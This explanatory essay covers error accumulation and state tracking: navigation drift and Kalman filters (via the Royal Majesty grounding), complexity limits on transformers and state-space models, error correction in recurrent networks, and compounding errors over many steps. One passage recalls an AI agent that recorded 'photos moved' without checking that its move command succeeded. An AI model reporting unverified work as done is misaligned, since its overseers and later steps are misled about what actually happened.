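Engineers who design navigation systems assume that drift will happen and try to calculate its size. They do this for inertial navigation, which aircraft and submarines use. Accelerometers measure changes in velocity, gyroscopes measure rotation, and a computer adds these up to estimate the vehicle's position. The *Royal Majesty* was not navigating this way, but inertial navigation drifts as dead reckoning does, and its errors can grow faster.

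Suppose an accelerometer has a constant error $b$. After a time $t$, the estimated velocity is wrong by $bt$. The computer adds up this growing velocity error to get the position, so the position error is

$$e(t) = \int_0^t b\tau\,d\tau = \tfrac{1}{2}bt^2.$$

A constant acceleration error of 0.02 metres per second squared puts the position off by 36 metres after one minute. *Inertial Error Integration* calculates that the error reaches 3,600 metres after ten minutes. The ship's position error grew only in proportion to time because the wind caused a roughly constant error in velocity rather than in acceleration.

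Woodman (2007), in *An introduction to inertial navigation*, left a small motion sensor still and calculated its position from 500 one-minute recordings. The average position error after a minute was 153 metres, although the vertical part was less than two metres. Most of the error came from the gyroscopes. If the computer is slightly wrong about which way is down, it counts a small part of gravity as horizontal acceleration. A tilt of only 0.05 degrees produces a false acceleration of 0.0086 metres per second squared, which by the formula above gives an error of about 15 metres after a minute. When Woodman added magnetometers, which sense direction from the Earth's magnetic field, the average error fell to around five metres, because they corrected the orientation estimate even though they didn't measure position.

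The formula holds only for short periods. *Inertial Error Growth and State Propagation* explains that an inertial system also uses its estimated position to work out which way is down, since this direction changes as a vehicle moves around the Earth. A position error therefore alters the correction for gravity, which pushes the estimate back toward the true position. The estimate overshoots, so the error oscillates with a period of about 84.4 minutes. Other errors can still accumulate in addition to this oscillation.

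### Predicting and correcting

A Kalman filter is a method for combining such an estimate with occasional fixes. It keeps both an estimate $\hat{x}$ and a variance $P$, which is the squared error it expects the estimate to have. Jurado, in *Navigation and State Estimation*, gives the version for a single quantity, such as position along a railway line. At each prediction, the filter moves the estimate forward and adds an amount $Q$ to the variance for whatever the model of the movement leaves out:

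$$P^- = P + Q.$$

When a fix $z$ with variance $R$ arrives, the filter calculates a gain $K$ and uses it to correct both numbers:

$$K = \frac{P^-}{P^- + R}, \qquad \hat{x}^+ = \hat{x}^- + K(z - \hat{x}^-), \qquad P^+ = (1-K)P^-.$$

The filter closes a fraction of the gap between its estimate and the fix, and this fraction is called the gain. The gain is close to one when the estimate is much less certain than the fix, and close to zero when the estimate is much more certain.

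Suppose the variance starts at zero and grows by 1 square metre at each step. After 100 steps it is 100, so the typical error is 10 metres. A fix with a variance of 4 then arrives. The gain is 100/104, or about 0.96, and the variance falls to 100 × 4/104, or about 3.8, which reduces the typical error to about 2 metres. After another 100 steps without a fix, the variance would be back above 100, whereas a fix of the same quality at every step would hold it at about 1.6.

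Suppose the typical error is still 10 metres but the filter's variance is only 0.1. The same fix produces a gain of 0.1/4.1, so the filter corrects only about 2.4% of the gap. If the estimate is 10 metres off and the fix happens to be exactly right, 9.76 metres of error remain. If the vehicle stopped and the filter added no further uncertainty, it would take 40 such fixes to remove half the original error.

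In practice, the filter might not use the fix at all. Cantone and Chirkis (2019) explain in *Safety Considerations With Kalman Filters* that filters commonly ignore measurements that fail a reasonableness test, which protects them against faulty instruments. With a variance of 0.1, the expected gap between the filter's estimate and the fix is about two metres, so a filter that rejects anything beyond three times the expected gap would discard the correct fix, which is 10 metres from the estimate. With the realistic variance of 100, the expected gap would be about 10 metres and the same fix would pass easily.

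This can happen because the filter calculates its variance from assumptions about the model and the sensors, not from its true error. Cantone and Chirkis note that a small $Q$ expresses the designer's confidence that the model is accurate and complete. If the model leaves out a steady current, the variance may stay small while the error grows. A long run of fixes that differ from the estimate in the same direction would suggest a problem, but the system can detect that pattern only if it records the fixes it rejects.

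A false fix causes the same problem. If a filter received the *Royal Majesty*'s dead-reckoned positions labelled as GPS, it would treat each one as a new measurement, accurate to about 100 metres. The filter's variance would stay low throughout the voyage while the real error grew to 17 miles, so a correct Loran-C position would look like the faulty one.

### Making the loss of a fix noticeable

An automated system that loses its fix has to report the loss, and the report has to reach the people and systems that rely on its position. The *Royal Majesty*'s receiver signaled the loss, but its signals reached neither the officers nor the autopilot. The NTSB recommended alarms that continue until someone switches them off, and systems that compare positions from several independent receivers and alert the crew when these differ.

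Louder alarms might not have been enough, because the officers were already used to brief losses of signal and might have come to treat an alarm at each one as routine. Comparing the GPS receiver's position with the Loran-C position would have been more informative because it would have shown the distance between them. An alarm based on that distance could have stayed silent during a brief interruption and still sounded when the gap reached several miles.

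Telling people to watch more carefully is not enough either. The NTSB cites research showing that people are poor at monitoring automated systems, and STN Atlas's manual warned that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing equipment that worked faultlessly. The GPS had worked well for about three years, which gave the officers good reason to trust it but no way of knowing whether it was working that day. A display that changed the ship's symbol on the map when the GPS lost its satellite signal would have shown the problem where the officers were already looking.

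The agent in the folder example had even less warning, because its empty output had no equivalent of the small "DR". It could still have written "move command sent, result not checked" in its notes instead of "photos moved", which would have given any later step that relied on the entry a reason to check.

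## Following a series of swaps and the limits of transformers

The *Royal Majesty*'s GPS receiver had no measurement of the current, so it could not have calculated the right position, however carefully it did so. A language model can lose track even when it has read every change correctly, because it still has to combine the changes. Researchers study this with a puzzle like the shell game, in which someone shuffles cups and the player has to say where one ended up. The puzzle leaves out most of what makes an agent's work hard, since nobody else touches the cups, no command fails and the list of swaps is complete.

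### Five cups and four swaps

Five cups labelled A to E stand in positions 1 to 5, and someone makes four swaps. The middle column of the table shows the order of the cups after each swap, worked out by hand. The last column shows what a person would record if they missed the second swap and made no other mistake.

| Positions swapped | True arrangement | Record that missed a swap |
|---|---|---|
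| Start | A B C D E | A B C D E |
| 1 and 3 | C B A D E | C B A D E |
| 3 and 5 | C B E D A | C B A D E |
| 2 and 5 | C A E D B | C E A D B |
| 1 and 2 | A C E D B | E C A D B |

Cup A ends where it began, after visiting positions 3, 5 and 2. The last swap moved the cup in position 2 to position 1, but identifying that cup requires knowing the earlier swaps. Their order matters too. If the first two swaps had been in the opposite order, cup A would have been in position 3 after them instead of position 5.

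The error in the record persists without growing, like the false note about the photographs. Each later swap rearranges the true cups and the recorded ones in the same way, so A and E stay interchanged and exactly two positions remain wrong, however many swaps follow.

Mathematicians call each rearrangement a permutation. Five objects have 120 permutations, which together form the group $S_5$, and carrying out one permutation after another always gives a third. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, define the word problem for such a group as computing the product

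$$g_1 \cdot g_2 \cdots g_n$$

for any sequence of its elements, whatever the length $n$. Here each $g_i$ is one rearrangement, and applying the product to the starting order gives the final one. Lists of simple swaps are as hard as lists of arbitrary permutations, because a few swaps can produce any permutation.

### What a fixed number of layers can compute

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, turns each token into a list of numbers and revises all these lists together in a series of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention updates each token's list using information from earlier tokens. The number of layers is the same for every input, so a longer sequence of swaps gives the model more to compute in parallel within each layer, but no more layers for steps that must happen in order.

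Complexity theorists make this precise by comparing transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve, where depth is the length of the longest path from input to output. The number of gates may grow polynomially with the length of the input, and each gate may take any number of inputs. Besides AND, OR and NOT gates, these circuits have majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. They are powerful enough to multiply, divide and sort numbers.

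*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) outlines why a constant-depth circuit with majority gates can compute a transformer's single pass. Each layer can be reproduced by such a circuit, which needs majority gates because attention averages over many tokens. Connecting the circuits for all the layers increases the depth, but the total is still constant because the model has a fixed number of layers.

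This argument assumes that the precision of the numbers inside the model grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Real models use a fixed number of bits. In *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023) explain that theorists often allow more because, with fixed precision, attention spread evenly over a long enough text would round down to zero everywhere. The assumption makes the transformer more powerful. With a constant number of bits, according to Kolaitis and Sengupta, it falls into a smaller class that has no majority gates.

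NC¹ is the class of problems solvable by circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length and whose gates each take at most two inputs. The cup problem belongs to this class because neighbouring permutations can be combined in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on. A thousand swaps take ten rounds, since $2^{10}$ is 1,024, and a million take twenty. Each combination is a lookup in a 120-by-120 table.

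David Barrington proved in the 1980s that the five-object problem is also complete for NC¹, which means that a simple translation can turn any problem in the class into a list of permutations of five objects. If constant-depth circuits could solve the cup problem at every length, they could solve everything in NC¹, and the two classes would be equal. The problem is easier with fewer cups. With three, for example, the answer depends on two running counts, one modulo two and one modulo three, and constant-depth circuits can keep both. Five is the smallest number of cups for which the problem doesn't break down into counts of this kind.

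So unless TC⁰ equals NC¹, no fixed transformer can solve the five-cup problem at every length in one pass. Most complexity theorists believe the classes differ, but this is a conjecture. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) describes proving strong limits on general TC⁰ circuits as a central open problem. AI has settled a related question, as Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports. In November 2026, Anthropic published a machine-checked proof that two classes of algebraic circuits, which add and multiply, are different. The proof concerns a different pair of classes, and papers on state tracking from the same month still treat TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ as an assumption.

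### State-space models have the same limit

State-space models look better suited to the cups. They read a text from left to right and carry a hidden state $h$, which they update at each token $x_i$:

$$h_i = A_i h_{i-1} + B_i x_i.$$

State-space models compute each state from the previous one, much as an agent updates its record. But Merrill and colleagues proved that two common designs, S4 and Mamba, can't solve the five-object problem for sequences of every length either, again assuming that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹.

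The proof depends on the matrices $A_i$, because unrolling the formula expresses the hidden state in terms of their products. S4 uses the same matrix at every step, so each product is a power of that matrix. Mamba's matrix changes with the input but is diagonal, so it only rescales each number in the state, and the product reduces to ordinary multiplication. Constant-depth circuits can compute both kinds of product, which puts both models in TC⁰ alongside the transformer. Unlike a series of swaps, rescaling gives the same result in any order, which gives some intuition for why these updates are poorly suited to tracking swaps.

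Ordinary recurrent networks avoid the limit because they apply a nonlinear function at every update and can compute the new arrangement after each swap. A state-space model can also avoid it if its transition matrix can vary freely with the input, because each swap can then have its own matrix that exchanges two entries of the state.

Merrill and colleagues also trained these networks on the 60 permutations of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce, which form an equally hard problem. The recurrent network and the modified state-space model needed only one layer, whatever the sequence length. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers to reach 90% accuracy as the sequences grew. These three also needed more layers for longer sequences on another 60-element problem, which constant-depth circuits can solve, so the theorem can't be the whole reason they struggled.

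*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) tested transformers and Gated DeltaNet, a newer recurrent design. One version of Gated DeltaNet can in theory express every problem with a finite number of states. The networks trained on lists of 8 to 256 changes that mixed swaps with new values. Transformers did not fully learn even the lengths they trained on. The more expressive Gated DeltaNet did, and it remained accurate up to about ten times the longest training length. Beyond that it too became unreliable, so a network may not learn a general solution even when its design can express one.

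### What trained transformers learn

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied how transformers track permutations internally. They generated a million sequences of 100 permutations and trained small language models to give the arrangement after each permutation. They then trained simple classifiers to read the arrangement from each layer's activations, and copied activations from a run on one sequence into a run on another to see which ones affected the answer.

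They found no sign that the networks updated the arrangement one permutation at a time. Some learned the paper's "associative algorithm", the pairwise scheme described above. Each position holds the combined effect of the last two permutations after the first layer, the last four after the second, and so on, so a list of 100 needs seven layers. Unlike dead reckoning, this method does not compute the arrangement after permutation 41 by updating the one after permutation 40, so an error in one answer need not carry over into the next.

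Other networks learned a parity-associative algorithm. They first computed whether the number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the 120 arrangements, and then used a similar pairwise scheme to find the remaining information. Which algorithm a network learned depended mostly on its design and starting weights, and in some cases only on the order of the training examples.

Both kinds of network were accurate up to roughly the length of their training sequences, beyond which accuracy fell steeply. In networks with the associative algorithm, the arrangement and its parity (odd or even) became unreliable at the same length. The parity-associative networks tended to fail at shorter lengths, and their parity was still right at lengths where the arrangement was already wrong, so a tester who checked only the parity would have missed the failure.

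*On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) suggests a reason for the sudden drop. Transformers trained on permutations appear to learn largely separate solutions for different sequence lengths. If so, they have no solution for a length that was absent from training. Li, Guo and Andreas leave open whether language models use the same mechanisms for situations described in ordinary language.

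According to *T^2MLR* (2026), the pairwise scheme is the shallowest known solution that transformers can learn, and it needs about $\log_2 N$ layers for $N$ permutations. Each additional layer doubles the number of permutations a model can track, so twenty layers would in principle cover a million swaps. However, training doesn't necessarily find such a solution, and very shallow models can track only short sequences. In *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026), a two-layer transformer did no better than chance beyond eight permutations. A similar model that fed its internal state back into its later computation solved sequences of every length up to 12 and half of those of length 16.

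### Writing down each arrangement

The limit applies to a single pass. Each token a model writes becomes part of the input to the next pass, so a model that writes out the arrangement after every swap only has to apply the next swap to the last arrangement it wrote. The amount of sequential computation then grows with the length of the text. Researchers call this intermediate text a chain of thought.

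Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a constant-depth transformer that writes $T$ intermediate steps can compute anything that a circuit with $T$ gates can. For the five cups, a number of steps proportional to the length of the list is enough. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, the transformer can compute nothing that it couldn't compute without them, so a few remarks at the end of a long list would not be enough in general. Writing steps at regular intervals would be enough, provided the model has enough layers to cover the swaps in between.

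These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, trained transformers on the 60-permutation problem with the intermediate states written out. The models remained accurate on sequences with 100 times as many permutations as they had layers. Their final layers contained groups of neurons that responded to particular states, regardless of which previous state and permutation had led there. This is good evidence that the models had learned the transition rules rather than relying on a pattern in the inputs.

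Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* that the standard training method can find such a solution, at least for a simplified one-layer transformer. When the task was to follow one object through permutations of several, however, their guarantee held only for problems up to a constant multiple of the training length. Many different permutations move a cup from position 2 to position 4, for example, and this overlap makes it harder for attention to pick out the relevant part of the text. They could extend the range by repeatedly training the model on its own solutions, doubling the length each time, up to a maximum set by the size of the problem.

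Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) reported a stricter result in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*. They asked which problems a transformer can learn from short written solutions and then solve at any length. With a fixed set of symbols and the usual ways of marking positions, their idealised model of learning guarantees this only for problems in TC⁰, even though written steps let a transformer *express* far more. One obstacle is retrieval, because the model has to find the right place in a growing text and pick out the latest of several entries about the same thing.

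Kraus and colleagues propose two changes to the text. Each place gets its own label, so the model can look it up by name, and each entry records a change from an old value to a new one. With both changes, the guarantee covers any computation. Three existing language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters also did better on tests when the text included such aids. For the folder agent, this suggests writing "invoice 14: moved from `inbox` to `finance`" instead of just "invoice 14: `finance`", though they tested small programs and formal puzzles, not agents.

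Lee (2026), in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, shows that recent models do much better when they can write intermediate steps. When a model with 27 billion parameters had to answer directly, it was right on only 3 of 100 lists of just two permutations. It usually gave the second permutation itself as the new arrangement. When it could write intermediate steps, it got 96 right.

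Lee also gave ten models five documents in which five people swap rooms 1,000 times, and asked for everyone's final room. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol solved all five by reasoning in text, while five of the other models solved at most one. Sonnet wrote a median of 3,092 tokens for 100 swaps, 9,037 for 300 and 27,661 for 1,000. This is about 30 tokens per swap at every length, as one would expect if it worked through the list in order. Nemotron-3-Ultra reached its output limit before answering on every 1,000-swap document. Five documents are too few to estimate success rates precisely, but they show that some current models can follow 1,000 swaps in text.

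### From cups to an agent's record

An agent writes as it works, so the theorem about a single pass doesn't apply to the agent as a whole. But it mostly writes a log of its actions, which is more like the list of swaps than the arrangement of the cups. Unless the agent also records the current state or reasons in text before it acts, it has to work out that state from the whole log in one pass.

Much of an agent's work is also easier than following swapped cups. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* distinguishes changes that set a new value, such as `x = 4`, from changes that depend on the old value, such as `x = x + 5`, and from swaps. Moving a file to a named folder is like setting a value. The latest move determines where the file is, so recording it corrects any earlier mistake about the file's location. Renaming folders is more like swapping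 cups. If the agent renames `old` to `archive` and then `drafts` to `old`, an earlier note that a file is in `old` points to the wrong folder. To find the file, the agent has to apply every later rename in order.

Current models' results on the benchmark follow this division. Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two versions of GPT-6 did well when each change set a new value. On additions and swaps, their accuracy fell to chance once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. Opus 5.5 solved all of Lee's 1,000-swap documents, so its limit evidently depends on the details of the task. The benchmark uses a different mix of changes from Lee's documents and presents the same problem in several formats. Format alone made a large difference to the smaller models in the study.

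The theorem doesn't explain the failure on additions, because constant-depth circuits can keep a running total modulo a fixed number, which is all these problems require. Nor does it explain why Lee's 27-billion-parameter model fails on two permutations. Lee says that the theorem concerns unlimited lengths and doesn't establish the cause of errors on finite inputs. Strobl and colleagues defend the use of unlimited lengths by arguing that practical inputs keep getting longer and that some predicted weaknesses already appear at modest lengths. That is a good reason to take the theorem seriously as a warning about tracking state without writing it down, but it doesn't show that a particular agent must drift on a 200-step task, and it can't predict how often one will. Those rates have to come from experiments, including experiments on how often models make mistakes in the states they write down.

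An agent that can run code can also let a program combine the swaps. Lee had models list only the swaps, in chunks of 50 lines, while a small program applied them in order. All seven models tested this way at every length solved all five 1,000-swap documents, including four models that had solved none of them alone. For Sonnet, the median time per document also fell from 136 seconds to 10.

The program's arithmetic is exact, but its answer is correct only if the swaps it receives are correct. In another of Lee's tests, a small model read 299 lists of 43,687 permutations each and passed them to a program. The model misread only one of the roughly 13 million permutations, the 278th in one list. The program carried that error forward, so its arrangement was wrong at all 43,410 positions from there to the end of the list. Checking the true arrangement once at any later point would have corrected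 the error.

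## Recurrent networks that hold a state but cannot correct it

The program in Lee's test stored every arrangement exactly, so only the one misread permutation made its answer wrong. A neural network stores an arrangement as a list of numbers, which can be slightly off even when the network has read every change correctly. Chung, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, prove that a common class of recurrent networks can't remove such small errors without also blurring the states they need to tell apart. They wanted to explain why state-space models often fail to learn tracking tasks that their design can handle in theory, as Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues (2026) had found in *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking*.

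### Affine and state-dependent updates

State-space models such as Mamba are affine recurrent networks, and so is Gated DeltaNet. They update the hidden state $h$ by a rule of the form

$$h_t = A(x_t)\,h_{t-1} + b(x_t).$$

The input $x_t$ determines the matrix $A$ and the vector $b$, and the current state has no influence on either.

An older design, the tanh network, passes the result through a nonlinear function:

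$$h_t = \tanh(W h_{t-1} + V x_t + c).$$

The tanh function maps every number into the range from −1 to 1 and is almost flat for inputs far from zero. It maps 2.0 and 2.2 to 0.964 and 0.976, shrinking a gap of 0.2 to 0.012, but it would leave the same gap around zero almost unchanged. How much the update shrinks an error therefore depends on the current state, and Chung and colleagues call such updates state-dependent.

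### Why an affine update leaves errors in place

Suppose a network records which of two states is true as a single number, 0 or 1. If it reads inputs that cancel out, such as the same swap made twice, the combined update should map 0 to 0 and 1 to 1. An affine update has the form $f(h) = ah + b$, so the first condition requires $b = 0$ and the second then requires $a = 1$. The combined update must therefore be $f(h) = h$, and a number that has slipped from 0 to 0.3 stays at 0.3.

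The general proof is just as short. Let $c_g$ be the hidden state that represents situation $g$, and let $F(h) = Ah + b$ be the combined effect of inputs that cancel out. If $F$ returns every $c_g$ exactly to itself, then for any two situations

$$A(c_g - c_{g'}) = F(c_g) - F(c_{g'}) = c_g - c_{g'},$$

because $b$ drops out of the subtraction. The matrix leaves the differences between valid states unchanged, so it also leaves unchanged any error made up of such differences. These are the errors that can turn one state into another. Chung and colleagues call this result affine neutrality. An affine network can still shrink errors at right angles to these directions, but those don't affect which valid state is nearest.

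The update $f(h) = h/2$ would reduce the error from 0.3 to 0.15, but it would also move the valid state 1 to 0.5. A state-dependent update can avoid this. For example, $f(h) = 3h^2 - 2h^3$ leaves 0 and 1 unchanged, and applying it repeatedly moves 0.3 to 0.216, 0.120, 0.040 and 0.005. This update moves the number towards the nearest valid state, which is the right one only if the error is below a half, so a number that has drifted from 0 to 0.6 ends up at 1.

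### How a small residual adds up

No trained network returns its states exactly, so each round of cancelling inputs adds a small residual error. If $e(t)$ is the error in the state-separating directions after $t$ rounds and $\eta_j$ is the residual from round $j$, a corollary of the theorem gives

$$e(t) = e(0) + \sum_{j=0}^{t-1}\eta_j.$$

The starting error does not change, and the residuals add up. If the residuals have a steady average $\bar\eta$, their total grows in proportion to the number of rounds, like the bias in a walker's estimate.

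Whether the network can still give the right answer depends on how far apart its states are. To measure this, Chung and colleagues ran many sequences and grouped the hidden states at each step by the true state. The spread $R$ is the average distance from a hidden state to the centre of its group, and the separation $M$ is the smallest distance between two centres. They measured both after applying $W_{\text{out}}$, the matrix that turns the hidden state into an answer. Their distinguishability ratio is $q = R/M$. While $q$ is below one half, a hidden state at the average distance is still closer to its own centre than to any other, so they call one half the readability threshold. If the separation stays constant, $q$ reaches the threshold after about

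$$T_{\text{cross}} \approx \frac{M}{2\,\lVert W_{\text{out}}\bar\eta\rVert}$$

rounds. With states at 0 and 1, a steady residual of 0.002 per round would take 250 rounds to reach the midpoint. Random residuals of the same typical size would take about 62,500. The formula also requires the drift to differ between sequences, because a drift they all shared would move the centres as well and leave $R$ unchanged.

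### Training on 60 steps and testing on 1,000

In the three main tasks Chung and colleagues used, networks had to track whether a count was odd or even (parity), a count modulo six, or the arrangement of three cups. Constant-depth circuits can solve all three, so the limit that applies to five cups does not explain failures on these tasks.

Training began with sequences of two inputs and moved to longer ones, up to 60, as accuracy improved. The tests used lengths from 100 to 1,000 in steps of 100. The table gives the longest sequences on which selected networks were at least 90% accurate, first with one layer and then with two. Each figure is the best of 81 training runs, and a dash means that no run mastered the training sequences.

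| Network | Update | Parity | Count modulo six | Three cups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | Affine | – / 60 | – / 60 | – / – |
| Negative Mamba | Affine | 1,000 / 1,000 | 100 / 200 | 100 / 200 |
| Gated DeltaNet | Affine | 1,000 / 1,000 | – / 100 | – / 200 |
| Gated DeltaProduct | Affine | 1,000 / 1,000 | 400 / 200 | 400 / 200 |
| Token-gated network | Affine | 1,000 / 700 | 300 / 400 | 500 / 1,000 |
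| tanh network | State-dependent | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| State-gated network | State-dependent | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |

The dashes provide little evidence about drift, since a network that can't learn the task has no accurate state to lose. Affine networks that learned sequences of length 60 but failed on longer ones provide better evidence.

Several affine networks reached 1,000 on parity, but an uncorrected error can go unnoticed on this task. With states at 0 and 1, the affine update $f(h) = 1 - h$ switches between them. A state that starts at 0.3 instead of 0 alternates between 0.3 and 0.7, and picking whichever of 0 and 1 is nearer still gives the right answer each time. Six states spaced evenly around a circle leave half as much room for error as two opposite states on the same circle.

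The token-gated network is the more surprising exception, because its best run with two layers reached 1,000 on the three cups. Across three random seeds with the same settings, it averaged 467 with a standard deviation of 462, whereas both state-dependent networks reached 1,000 with every seed.

A nonlinear function isn't enough by itself. When Chung and colleagues replaced tanh with other functions that act on single numbers or pairs of numbers, the network still tracked three cups for 1,000 steps. It failed with functions that rescale the whole hidden state, though they tried only one setting for each, with three seeds. They suggest, as an intuition rather than a proof, that such rescaling treats all the directions that separate states nearly alike.

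*M²RNN* (Mishra, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar difference on a three-cup task after training on sequences of length 128. Two state-dependent designs remained at least 99.5% accurate up to length 512, while the affine Gated DeltaProduct was nearly perfect up to length 256 and then declined.

### Adding noise to the hidden state

To test correction directly, Chung and colleagues added a small random error to the hidden state at step 20 of the three-cup task. They compared the disturbed network with an undisturbed copy that received the same inputs. By step 1,000, the difference in the tanh network had fallen to about five millionths of its original size.

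In Mamba, 26% of the error remained at step 60, and in Negative Mamba, 47% remained at step 100. Both networks shrink everything in the hidden state, so they reduced the error without selectively correcting it. In the token-gated network, the error had grown by a factor of about 400 billion by step 500, yet with one layer the network tracked the cups for longer than any other affine design. The distances between its valid states grew along with its errors, so the ratio of error to distance stayed fairly stable. The theorem would require a perfect affine tracker to leave the error exactly unchanged, but none of these networks did. The test measured error across the whole hidden state, not just along the directions that separate valid states.

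The distinguishability ratio predicted failure better than the size of the error did. Across 107 runs on the three-cup task, the step at which $q$ crossed one half correlated at 0.87 with the longest sequence the network could handle, both on logarithmic scales. This supports the account, but both quantities depend on how much the states overlap in the same output, so some correlation was likely. Chung and colleagues could not measure $\bar\eta$ in a trained network, so they did not test the formula for $T_{\text{cross}}$.

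Networks also tended to fail later than the threshold suggests, with a median ratio of 0.97. One likely reason is that an error of half the separation causes a wrong answer only if it points towards another state.

### An affine network that hardly drifts

How long a network tracks state accurately depends on the size of its residuals as well as on affine neutrality. In *The Automaton Underneath*, Howe (2026) trained affine networks to follow one of five objects through sequences of 32 permutations. Each input reflected the hidden state several times and then added a vector $b$. At step 512, the typical network was right 20% of the time, no better than guessing. When Howe removed $b$ and retrained the networks, accuracy at step 512 was 100%.

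Reflections preserve distances, so the network without $b$ can't correct errors either, but it makes almost none. Howe also started some networks from an exact hand-built solution, with $b$ set to zero but free to change. Training increased $b$, and accuracy at step 512 fell to 23%. Most of the networks that counted modulo three still lost track of the count without $b$.

### Snapping back to a valid state

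A perfect affine tracker works like a walker's path integration without a leak. It adds every change to a running total, so any error stays in the total. A leak, which makes the total decay over time, would shrink old errors but also the true distance.

A walker can't escape this trade-off without an outside reference, because position is continuous. Being 4.3 metres from the start is as possible as being 4 metres away, so the walker can't detect an error from the estimate alone. Three cups, however, have only six arrangements. A hidden state that lies between two of them can't be exactly right, and a state-dependent network can move it to the nearest one without observing the cups again.

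This kind of correction removes small numerical errors but not mistakes about what happened. If the network misreads a swap, its hidden state ends up representing a valid but wrong arrangement, and the correction keeps it there. Only a new observation of the actual arrangement can reveal the mistake.

An affine network can't correct its own state, but it can use a correction supplied in its input. Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, point out that an input showing the complete true state can set $A$ to zero and put the correct state in $b$, which erases the old state and its errors. Partial information is harder to use. In one of their examples, a program may or may not swap items 2 and 3, and then prints that item 2 is in its original place. Item 3 must then be in its original place too, but the simple linear update they analyse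 leaves the entry for item 3 at one half. Each repetition halves the entry again. The network can rescale it when producing an answer, but eventually the entry becomes too small for the computer to store.

### Large models and written records

Chung and colleagues trained small networks on five tasks with at most 12 states each. They did not test language models, and their analysis of hidden states does not cover attention. This omission matters because several large models already combine attention with affine recurrent layers. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) list Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear among them, and their own model has three Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer. The attention layers in such models still have access to the original text, so an error in one recurrent layer does not necessarily make the answer wrong.

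The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic, whereas computers round numbers. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* proves that rounding lets one version of Gated DeltaNet compute whether a sequence has an even length, although an earlier proof had ruled this out for exact arithmetic. In the paper's experiments, Gated DeltaNet, an affine network, remained accurate on lists of 64,000 changes, 250 times the longest in its training, when each change set or increased a value. The seven-billion-parameter Olmo Hybrid performed at chance even on short lists that included swaps, which suggests that it had never learned the task. The benchmark scores only answers, so it can't show whether errors built up inside any of these models.

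Adding state-dependent layers to large models slows training, because the network must compute their updates one token at a time, while it can process affine updates for many tokens in parallel. Mishra and colleagues limited the slowdown by replacing only one recurrent layer in a hybrid model, which kept training speed within 6% of the original. The change improved scores on long texts, but they did not test whether error correction was the reason.

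Errors in an agent's written notes enter when the agent writes them, not through the gradual drift the theorem describes. The harness stores the words "photos moved" exactly, and rereading them doesn't make them less accurate. The formula for $T_{\text{cross}}$ therefore can't predict how soon such notes will become unreliable. Snapping back to a nearby valid state can't correct a false note either, because it is as well formed as a true one. The same problem applies to a running total, since almost any number is a possible value.

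## Keeping a running total over many steps

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested how long language models can keep a running total correct. They gave each model a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each with a value between −99 and 99. At every turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its value, add it to the total and report the result. If "alarm" is worth 88 and "coach" −31, the total goes from 0 to 88 and then to 57. The task requires no planning, and the dictionary and all the model's earlier answers stay in its context.

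The tests covered seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Each model ran through 100 sequences and had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Turn accuracy is the share of turns in which a model correctly updates its own last answer, even if that answer was wrong. Task accuracy is the share of sequences with no mistakes up to a given turn.

All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet Qwen3-32B, which lasted longest, had made a mistake in more than half of its sequences within 15 turns. Neither the lookup nor the addition was hard on its own, since models that did only one of them stayed nearly perfect. Accuracy declined slowly when the models were given the numbers and only had to keep the sum, and much faster when they also had to look up each number.

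### What independent errors would predict

Suppose a model makes an error with probability $e$ at each step, whatever happened before, and never repairs one. It gets through one step with probability $1-e$ and through $H$ steps with probability $(1-e)^H$, so the chance of at least one error is

$$P = 1-(1-e)^H.$$

| Error rate per step | Over 100 steps | Over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63.4% | 99.996% |
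| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63.2% |

To find how far a model can go, let $p = 1-e$ be its accuracy per step and $s$ the chance of an error-free run that the user will accept. Setting $p^H = s$ and taking logarithms gives

$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

When $e$ is small, $\ln(1-e)$ is close to $-e$, so the horizon at even odds is about $0.693/e$, and halving the error rate doubles it. A model that improves from 98% to 99% accuracy per step goes from 34 steps to 69, and at 99.9% it reaches 693. A single-step test would show that last improvement as less than one percentage point, which is why Sinha and colleagues think short benchmarks can make progress look slower than it is.

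By this formula, a model that is 99.9% accurate per step can run for only ten steps if it needs a 99% chance of making no errors.

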